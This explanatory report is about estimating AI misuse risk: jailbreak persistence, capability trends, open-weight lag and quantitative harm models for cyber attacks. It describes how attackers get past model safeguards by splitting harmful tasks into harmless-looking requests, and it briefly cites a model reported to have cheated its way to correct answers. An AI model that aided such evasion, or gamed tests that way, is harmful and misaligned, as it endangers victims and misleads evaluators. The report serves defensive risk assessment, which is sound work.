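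In the example, the safeguards prevent 0.7 successful attacks a year, but releasing the model still adds 0.2 compared with not releasing it. Clymer and colleagues call this remaining increase the uplift, and the developer would compare it with a limit set in advance. Nobody knows precisely how many attempts there would be or how much damage each would do, but neither affects the share of attacks that the safeguards prevent, which would be 70 percent here whether there were 5 attempts a year or 500. That share does depend heavily on how much time attackers are willing to spend, which is also hard to measure.

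### Why hours to a jailbreak are not enough

The 60 extra days in the example assume that the attacker has to keep evading the safeguards. If the attacker could find a universal jailbreak in seven hours and use it for every request, the delay would be less than a day. Nearly the same 20 percent of attackers would carry on, and the safeguards would prevent almost nothing. A developer therefore needs to measure how long a jailbreak keeps working as well as how long it takes to find. Fixing jailbreaks within a day and banning accounts can force the attacker to repeat the work of evading the safeguards.

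The seven-hour figure is also for experts. A novice might need far longer working alone, or almost no time after finding a working jailbreak online. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep testing after release and to search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as attackers would.

Clymer and colleagues used simulations to check how quickly the developer would need to act on the red team's findings. In their example, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, and the risk passes the limit about three months later because attackers need time to do the rest of the work. A developer who responds within one month would be in time. The three-month estimate, like the figures in the table, depends on assumed values, and Clymer and colleagues describe the whole calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

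The argument also works much better for some threats than others. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, or when the harm follows quickly. Building a biological weapon would take a novice months. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's hardest cyber range took just over five hours, so an attacker with a working jailbreak could finish a comparable attack on the day they found it. A one-month response would come too late to stop that attacker, though it could still protect later victims. For fast attacks, the safeguards have to work at the first attempt or stop the session while it is in progress.

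The estimate also assumes that safeguards change how long an attack takes but not what the attacker asks for. Attackers can respond to a refusal by asking for something else.

### Harmful tasks split into innocent-looking requests

In January 2025, a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Beforehand, he had asked ChatGPT about separate matters, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that tests built around openly harmful requests miss much real misuse. The case doesn't show how much ChatGPT helped him, since he could have looked up some of the answers elsewhere.

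Brown and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by splitting up a task. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and that weak open-weight models usually got wrong. In the main tests, a small open-weight model broke each question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to a stronger model and used the replies to choose an answer. The table compares the share of questions answered correctly using this method, asking directly and using the best conventional jailbreak they tried.

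| Strong model | Asked directly | Best conventional jailbreak | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Splitting the questions helped most with GPT-5, which had the best defences against the other approaches. It helped less with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly. Half of the answers could be obtained from GPT-5 in pieces, but someone who judged it by its refusals would have concluded that it gave almost no help.

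This also shows a limit of the capability-gap curve. Brown and colleagues ran one of the jailbreak methods from Panfilov and colleagues' study with the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and it succeeded on only 13 percent of the questions against GPT-5. The curve predicts a low rate when a weak model attacks a strong one. When the small model split the questions instead, it didn't have to trick GPT-5, because the parts gave GPT-5 no obvious reason to refuse.

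The percentages overstate what an attacker would gain in practice. Picking the right option from a list is easier than carrying out a biological task, and a guess is sometimes correct. Brown and colleagues also had no independent answer key and counted an answer as correct if three strong models had agreed on it. The comparison between the columns is more reliable than any single figure because every column uses the same questions and scoring.

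Filters that check one request at a time have little evidence of misuse when a harmful task is split across several requests. Brown and colleagues measured how often a standard safety classifier rated a harmful prompt as more suspicious than a harmless one. It did so 60 percent of the time for split requests and 71 percent for conventional jailbreaks, where guessing would give 50 percent. Training the classifier on examples of each attack raised these figures to 76 and 89 percent, respectively.

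A service can do better by looking at everything a user has asked. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a larger model judge them together. For that model, the figure rose from 71 percent for single prompts to 86 percent for users. But false alarms increased sharply when harmful requests were only a small part of a user's activity. The service must also know which requests come from the same person, but an attacker may have several accounts or use several companies' models.

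Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of a service's 100,000 users are planning an attack, and the detector catches 80 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 8 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. The company could review those accounts by hand, but banning them all automatically would be hard to justify. An estimate of misuse prevented should therefore count only the flagged attackers whom the company would stop.

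AISI's method can account for requests split into parts, since its red-teamers may use any input that gets them the information. If splitting is quick, the curve of requests fulfilled over time will rise steeply and the estimated benefit of the safeguards will fall. A test that only counts how often a model refuses a fixed list of harmful prompts cannot measure this effect.

### From a small test to a large deployment

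A safeguard test might include a thousand requests, while a popular service handles billions a day. If one request in 100,000 gets a harmful answer, the chance of seeing at least one such answer in n independent requests is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100,000 requests on average, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 0.9 percent over 900 requests and about 59 percent over 90,000. A test of 900 requests would therefore almost certainly find no harmful answers, while a deployed service handling 90,000 would probably give at least one. The true rate could also be much higher. By the calculation used earlier for failed attacks, finding no harmful answers in 900 requests is compatible with a rate as high as 0.33 percent, which would mean about 300 harmful answers in 90,000 requests.

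In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by estimating the chance that each request produces the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Because a model's output is partly random, the same request can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. A test that produces no harmful answers can still show that some requests are much more likely than others to produce one.

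The risk in a large deployment comes mostly from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. To forecast how high these will go, Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that one of them, the Gumbel pattern, applies after they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

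ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If ψ(n) is the score that only one request in n exceeds, then for large n

ln(1/n) = a·ψ(n) + b, so ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n and convert the score back into a probability. (Their printed version of the last step has the sign of b reversed.)

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor. Suppose that the top 1 percent of requests in a test have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1 percent have at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The magnitude of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will fall to about 2.7 for the top request in 10,000 and about 1.8 for the top request in 100,000. That last request would get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, a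 far higher rate than for any request in the test.

### How well the forecasts worked

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each, then used a small sample to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger one. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

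Across all the sample sizes tested, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Many of the true probabilities were so small that even a large relative error would make no practical difference, but a developer can't assume that the worst errors will always occur in those cases. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and 34 percent of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of looking at the highest ones, was too low 72 percent of the time.

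Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because Jones and colleagues could calculate that with little computation. But a model can give the same information in many other words. A smaller test sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key terms. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most effective request would succeed more than half the time. This test is closer to what matters for misuse, though an answer can contain the right term and still be useless.

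To apply the forecast, a developer also has to set n to the number of requests that seek the harmful information, not the total number that the service handles. If a service receives a billion requests a day and one in a million seeks that information, it receives 1,000 such requests a day and reaches 90,000 in 90 days. A service with a tenth of the traffic would take about two and a half years. The risk from the same model with the same safeguards can therefore depend on how many people use it, so a forecast for a limited release doesn't apply to a public one.

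The largest deployment that Jones and colleagues simulated had 500,000 requests. They expect the method to extend to much larger numbers but could not check this because generating the requests for comparison would have cost too much.

The forecasts also assume that later requests resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, but real attackers learn from refusals and share what works. Once someone publishes a successful jailbreak, thousands of people can use it, and requests that would have been one in 100,000 quickly become common. The method is better at estimating how often existing kinds of request will get through than at predicting new kinds. Jones and colleagues suggest running it continuously on real traffic, which would let a developer update the forecast as attackers adapt.

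## Projecting to later models and wider availability

A demonstration goes out of date in two ways. Developers release models that can do more than the tested one, and ordinary attackers get access to models as good as the tested one. A bank planning its security for next year needs to estimate when each will happen. The first estimate relies on trends in the length of tasks that the best models can complete, and the second on how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

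### Task length and doubling times

AISI's cyber trend starts from human working times. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each of its short cyber tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then runs each model with 2.5 million tokens per task and uses the success rates to estimate its time horizon at 80 percent reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the horizon was 16 minutes. Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

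H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and D is the doubling time in months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the doubling time D at 8 months in November 2025, published that figure in December, and lowered its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first estimate implies growth by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, and the second by a factor of 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9. Over two years the factors are 8 and 34, so an error in D matters more in longer projections.

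Leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's cyber trends had predicted.

Doubling times are a poor way to predict when models will be capable of a particular attack. The Last Ones, a range that takes an expert 20 hours, is 6.2 doublings from Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes. At 4.7 months per doubling, models would reach 20 hours in early 2028, but Mythos Preview completed the range in April 2026. Much of the difference comes from the definition of the horizon, which requires 80 percent reliability on 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview had 100 million tokens and succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. Sonnet 4.5 was also somewhat behind the best cyber models of its time, which makes the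 projected date a little too late. An attacker who can retry and pay for more computation may therefore complete a task of a given length well before the projected date.

The token cap may also hide some of the growth. Recent models benefit most from larger token budgets, so the horizon available to a well-funded attacker has probably grown faster than the horizon measured under the cap.

### After the jump of April 2026

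AISI's short tasks can no longer measure the newest models. The longest takes a human 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved it every time, so the model's time horizon could be slightly over 12 hours or many times that. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them, so even their stated lengths are uncertain.

Epoch AI's combined cyber index partly avoids this problem because it includes newer, harder benchmarks. It puts the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026 about 7 months ahead of trend (90 percent interval 3 to 13). On the old trend, a model this good would have appeared around November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. Much of the lead comes from benchmarks that test attack, namely ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and an Anthropic benchmark of flaws in smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency).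 Only one benchmark in the index is explicitly about defence, so the index is weak evidence of how quickly defenders are gaining.

AISI wrote in May that it could not tell whether the April jump was a one-off or part of a new, faster trend. If it was a one-off, later models might improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, or hardly improve until the old trend caught up. If development has sped up, models will keep moving further ahead of the old trend. In June, Epoch found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview, which is consistent with a one-off.

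Later evidence suggests continued rapid progress. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cites the two models' success as evidence of a rapid advance since April. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying there is currently no evidence that the acceleration will slow.

These results make a stall after April unlikely, but we can't calculate a new doubling time from them. The published Zero Energy results cover three models, all from OpenAI, and each model either always failed or always succeeded. The results also surprised AISI. For planning, it is safer to consider several doubling times, including one shorter than 4.7 months, than to rely on a single estimate.

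A smooth trend can also hide the point at which an attack first becomes possible. ExploitBench, for example, gives credit for partial progress, so a newer model can score higher than an older one even if neither can produce a complete exploit. In tests reported in July 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, its newer rival Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and the leading US models averaged 76 percent. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, neither open-weight model gained full control on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so on 20.

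A month later, the open-weight GLM-5.3 did produce complete exploits on this benchmark, in 12 percent of Anthropic's attempts. These results aren't closely comparable with those from the July tests. Mythos Preview succeeded in only 14 percent of Anthropic's attempts, while the leading US models averaged roughly 50 percent in July, so the testers probably used different set-ups or counting rules. Still, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits soon after two open-weight models had produced none, so a forecast should treat completed attacks separately from partial scores.

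### How far open-weight models lag behind

When an open-weight model matches the capability shown in a demonstration, anyone who can pay to run the model can use that capability, because users can remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. AISI pairs each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases.

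On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier. On the longer ranges, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of 5 months. AISI puts the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

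That summary leaves out V4-Pro's weakest result. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released 7 months earlier and which was behind the best cyber models. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than 7 months on that range. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

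Other estimates are similar. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June the AISI official Andrew Strait put the lag at five to seven months. In December, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put it at four to six months, citing AISI's work. The estimates since June overlap too much to show whether the lag is still shrinking.

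When the best models are improving quickly, a model only a few months behind them can be much less capable. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is 4 to 7 months behind has a horizon 55 to 36 percent as long as theirs. If progress speeds up further, the same lag will mean a larger difference in capability.

Cost also matters to attackers, and the open-weight models were cheaper. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro made less progress, so it is less of a bargain than its price suggests.

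The lag gives a rough date for wide availability, but some attackers will get access sooner. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports an NCSC warning that attackers use cheap open models and also buy access to AI models from illegal resellers. Others may jailbreak a closed model.

### Checking the projection for The Last Ones

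Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. If AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026.

This projection assumes that open-weight models repeat the April jump, which AISI said its measurements could not predict. If they followed the old trend instead, they would take much longer, reaching Mythos Preview's level between March and June 2027. On Epoch's figures, closed models on the old trend would have reached that level about 7 months after April. Open-weight models would then have needed another 4 to 7 months.

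The first completion came earlier than either projection. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts with the same 100-million-token budget. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to release its parameters by 27 July. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released them.

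Whether Kimi K3 matched Mythos Preview depends on the measure. The difference between 1 and 3 completions in ten attempts could easily be due to chance, since two models with the same true success rate of 20 percent would differ by at least two completions about 39 percent of the time. But Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, which is closer to the 16 completed by Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, than to the 22 completed by Mythos Preview in April. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so Mythos Preview's five-step lead is substantial. By July, the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best closed models had completed the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

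Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was a meaningful improvement over GLM-5.2 on long attacks but had no verified successes on Irregular's harder FrontierCyber tests.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, at the start of the projected window. In Anthropic's comparison on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), published by Anthropic, concludes that malicious actors now have access to models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and defends its decision to restrict Mythos Preview, so independent tests are a useful check.

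Those tests suggest a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 matches the level the best closed models had reached on Epoch's cyber index 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, that was January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once. Irregular had seen similar progress from closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

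| Measure | Open-weight model | Similar closed-model result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First completion of The Last Ones | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Under 4 months |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 5 months |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 4 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Best closed models, January or February 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
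| Irregular's multistage scenarios | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Closed models from December 2025 onwards | Up to 8 months |

The projection was about right for writing exploits and slightly too late for completing the range once. On Epoch's broader index, GLM-5.3 had not reached Mythos Preview's level in August. A projection should therefore specify what counts as a match. One completion in ten attempts may be enough for a criminal who can attack many weak networks, but someone with only one chance at a target needs much higher reliability.

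### Why the measured lag can mislead

Later models may do well partly because their training data contains more of the answers. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had deliberately inserted into open-source code. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model was helped by code it reconstructed from memory. Knowing the original code makes the changed part easier to spot. The same memory could help an attacker with well-known software, but it would be little use against a company's private code. Irregular had also seen closed models reconstruct code from memory, so we don't know how much this distorts the comparison between open and closed models.

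Better scaffolds, however, could shorten the lag. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models on their ability to carry out cyber attacks, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, adding software that connected the model to hacking tools and kept it on task closed a 67-point gap and made it a rival to Mythos. Booz Allen had not tested open-weight models with optimised scaffolds, though it thinks fully capable combinations already exist. The same scaffold might improve Mythos too, so a fair measurement of the lag would use the best available scaffold for each model.

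The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that in a November comparison by the testing company Vals, a DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the tasks on two simulated company networks, against 81 percent for OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. Without scores for older closed models on the same tests, we can't tell how many months DeepSeek's model trails by from the gap of 8 percentage points.

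A lag measured on cyber attacks doesn't carry over to other fields either. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, compared with the six to seven months Barry found for cyber. The Decoder suggests that distillation (training one model on another's answers) may explain such differences. A US official has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with attacks, so the copied answers would contain little of that skill. This explanation is plausible but untested, and GLM-5.3's results a month later show that an open-weight model can acquire the skill somehow.

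AISI says that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. There is less evidence for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. Even if the benchmark lags are equal, the consequences differ, because an open-weight model can carry out much of a cyber attack itself, while one that matches a closed model on biology questions still leaves the laboratory work to its user.

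### How defenders can use the interval

The interval gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have similar ones. Anthropic took this approach when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, who have used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after the partners got access.

Users remain exposed to a software flaw until they receive the fix, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, had published the code for some security fixes before sending them to users. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to develop working exploits against six recent Firefox releases, with about $1,000 of computation. The exploits could let a malicious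 web page read files on a visitor's computer and steal saved passwords without the visitor clicking on anything.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash and two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. Kumari reports that the model combined the two into an exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computation, and cost $20.40.

Defenders therefore have enough time only if the lag is longer than they need to find flaws, fix them and deliver the fixes. If a supplier takes three months to repair a flaw and its customers take two more to install the update, a four-month lag is too short. The lag no longer helps with flaws that have a published fix, because open-weight models can already exploit some of them. Help Net Security reports that Haigh advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days, and to replace or disconnect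 internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor.

Haigh also expects open-weight models comparable to the Astra models to become available during 2027. Given his lag of four to six months, models comparable to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would arrive between January and March 2027, and models comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in December, between April and June. Like the August-to-November projection, these dates assume that open-weight models will repeat the latest jump.

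Attackers are already using less capable models. Folha de Pernambuco reports that the NCSC has seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which made services unavailable or breached systems. None of the flaws involved was new, but according to the NCSC, attackers could now exploit them faster and more persistently at low cost.

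## Turning demonstrated capability into an estimate of harm

More AI-assisted attacks, such as those the NCSC has seen since September 2026, don't necessarily mean proportionally more harm. That depends on how many of them succeed and how much each success costs. Risk analysts multiply how often an event happens by how bad it is, and for misuse it helps to split the first part into three:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

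*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates these four terms separately because AI can affect each one differently. A model might bring in new attackers, let existing ones attack more often, make each attack more likely to succeed, or open up more valuable targets. A demonstration gives direct evidence about only one of these terms.

| Term | What a demonstration contributes | What has to come from elsewhere |
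|---|---|---|
| Attackers | A hint, if the attack takes little skill | How many people want to attack and can get the model |
| Attempts per attacker | The time and money one attempt takes | Whether attackers use the savings to attack more |
| Chance of success | A rate under test conditions | The effect of defences, safeguards and the attacker's own skill |
| Damage per success | Almost nothing | What victims lose |

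Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, which helps estimate the chance of success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy helps estimate how many attempts a group could afford. Neither figure helps estimate how many groups there are or what a victim loses.

NIST's draft guidance concerns only the misuse risk that a model adds. An analyst therefore has to estimate the risk twice, once for a world without the model and once for a world with it.

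### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attack 5 companies a year, succeed 10 percent of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected harm is 100 × 5 × 0.10 × $1 million, or $50 million a year. If a new model lets each group attack 10 companies a year and raises the success rate to 14 percent, the expected harm rises to 100 × 10 × 0.14 × $1 million, or $140 million a year.

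A demonstration could support only $20 million of the $90 million that the model adds. If the success rate rises to 14 percent and the groups still make 5 attempts each, the total rises by $20 million, to $70 million. The remaining $70 million of the increase depends on the groups attacking twice as often, and a test of the model can't show whether they will.

Changing one input at a time shows how much the $140 million depends on each. The ranges are invented too.

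| Input | Range | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 80 to 150 | $112 million to $210 million |
| Attempts per group | 5 to 20 | $70 million to $280 million |
| Chance of success | 10% to 20% | $100 million to $200 million |
| Damage per success | $0.3 million to $3 million | $42 million to $420 million |

In this example, the damage per success matters most because it is the least certain. Even if better testing established that the success rate is exactly 14 percent, the harm estimate could still be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Defenders could also respond to the extra attacks by cutting the success rate to 5 percent, which would return expected harm to $50 million.

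Average damage estimated from a few years of records can leave out rare disasters. Suppose there are 140 successes a year and one in a thousand costs $1 billion. Those disasters add about $1 million to the average damage per success and double the expected annual harm to about $280 million. But they happen only about once in seven years, so there is roughly a 50 percent chance that five years of records would contain none, and an estimate based on those records would miss half of the expected harm.

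### Whether attackers adopt the capability

The number of attempts depends on whether attackers find the model worth using. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that a capability test measures only part of what makes a model worth using, and that attackers are likely to adopt a technology if it cuts their costs, lets them reach many more victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them evade defences.

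An attack can suddenly become common once it is profitable. Suppose an attack costs a group $25,000 to attempt and earns it $200,000 when it works. At a 10 percent success rate, the group earns an average of $20,000 per attempt and loses money. At 14 percent, it earns $28,000 and makes a profit. A modest improvement in the success rate could therefore make an attack that nobody attempts into a common one. A large fall in cost could do the same, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2024 estimate by METR that AI costs about one-thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both can do.

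Phishing seems an obvious use for language models, which write fluent emails cheaply and are easy to use. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no sign that attacks surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as they should have if writing had been the main thing holding phishers back. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded no notable increase in phishing between 2022 and 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an independent non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom's free domain name programme. Its counts then stayed fairly stable into 2024.

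The drop suggests that phishers depended more on free web addresses than on good writing. Another possible explanation is that fluent writing is of little use to some scammers. Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most susceptible people reply. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also accept that adoption may have been slow, in which case the increase would come later.

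Their figures end in 2024, so they can't show the effect of later models. They also count attacks, so they would miss attacks becoming more effective. Resilience, a company that insures against cyber attacks, says in *AI is reshaping cyber risk* that in the first half of 2026 AI was making phishing and other deception of victims "dramatically more effective". If so, AI may have made attempts more likely to succeed without changing their number much. But the company's customers are not a sample of all victims, and its claims can't replace national counts of phishing in 2025 and 2026.

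Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested a more general use of AI. They wrote 100 neutrally phrased technical questions that an intruder might ask and put them to three leading models of 2024. The models answered at least 90 percent of the questions, and 33 to 55 percent of their answers were correct. Despite the high compliance rate, they judged the danger moderate, because this kind of help sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill but did not let complete novices carry out whole attacks.

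That judgement depended on how much the user had to know, and this has changed. The RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that by April 2026 AI had made offensive skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier RAND trial that found no statistically significant uplift. The newer finding is a reason to expect more potential attackers, but it doesn't show how many of them will choose to attack.

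### Building a model of the whole attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed published attempt to estimate all four terms. It models nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to sabotage of power networks and espionage by a leading state. One is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees, in which groups of about ten people break in through a public web application, steal the company's data, encrypt it and demand payment.

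They began with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help. From police, industry and government sources, they estimated that 10 such groups each make 200 attacks a year. To estimate the chance of success, they divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and multiplied the probabilities of the steps. They put the chance of moving through the company's network at 65 percent, for example, and the chance of collecting its data at 90 percent. The chance of completing all the technical steps came to 6.4 percent. They estimated damage at about $0.8 million per successful attack, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000, assuming that 30 percent of victims pay. Multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success gives about $102 million a year.

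They also checked whether this baseline was plausible. If the roughly 3,000 people they believe carry out ransomware attacks earned as much on average as these 100, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The analysis company Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million.

Next, Murray and colleagues chose a benchmark to represent AI's ability at each part of the attack. They kept two of more than 20 candidates: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies paid people to report. They used BountyBench for breaking in, running code and gaining higher privileges, and for the number of groups and attempts. They used Cybench for moving through the network, encryption, extortion and damage.

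Experts then estimated how each term would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. Each gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They discussed the results and then estimated again. Ransomware alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so Murray and colleagues used human experts only for that scenario. For the other eight, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. They also ran the ransomware scenario with Claude for comparison.

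Finally, they turned the estimates into probability distributions and drew from them 100,000 times, multiplying the terms each time. This gave a range of possible annual losses instead of a single figure.

### What the models found

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with late-2025 AI, and rose further with an AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. The table gives the most likely values for the ransomware scenario. The baseline comes from Murray and colleagues' research, and the other two columns come from Claude's estimates. The success rates and damage figures in those two columns combine several of the published values.

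| | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of technical success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product | $102 million | $258 million | $590 million |

No term in the middle column doubles, but expected harm rises about 2.5-fold because the increases multiply. The products are useful only for comparison with the baseline, which Murray and colleagues calculated in the same way. They warn that multiplying the most likely values is statistically unsound, so they ran the simulation.

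In the simulation, the most likely annual loss was $103 million with the AI of late 2025 and $196 million with the stronger AI. The simulated losses have a long upper tail, so their average is well above their most likely value. The small gap between the $103 million and the baseline of $102 million therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. The 5th and 95th percentiles were $9 million and $1.7 billion for the AI of late 2025, and $30 million and $2.9 billion for the stronger one. These ranges overlap so much that they give little idea of the size of the increase.

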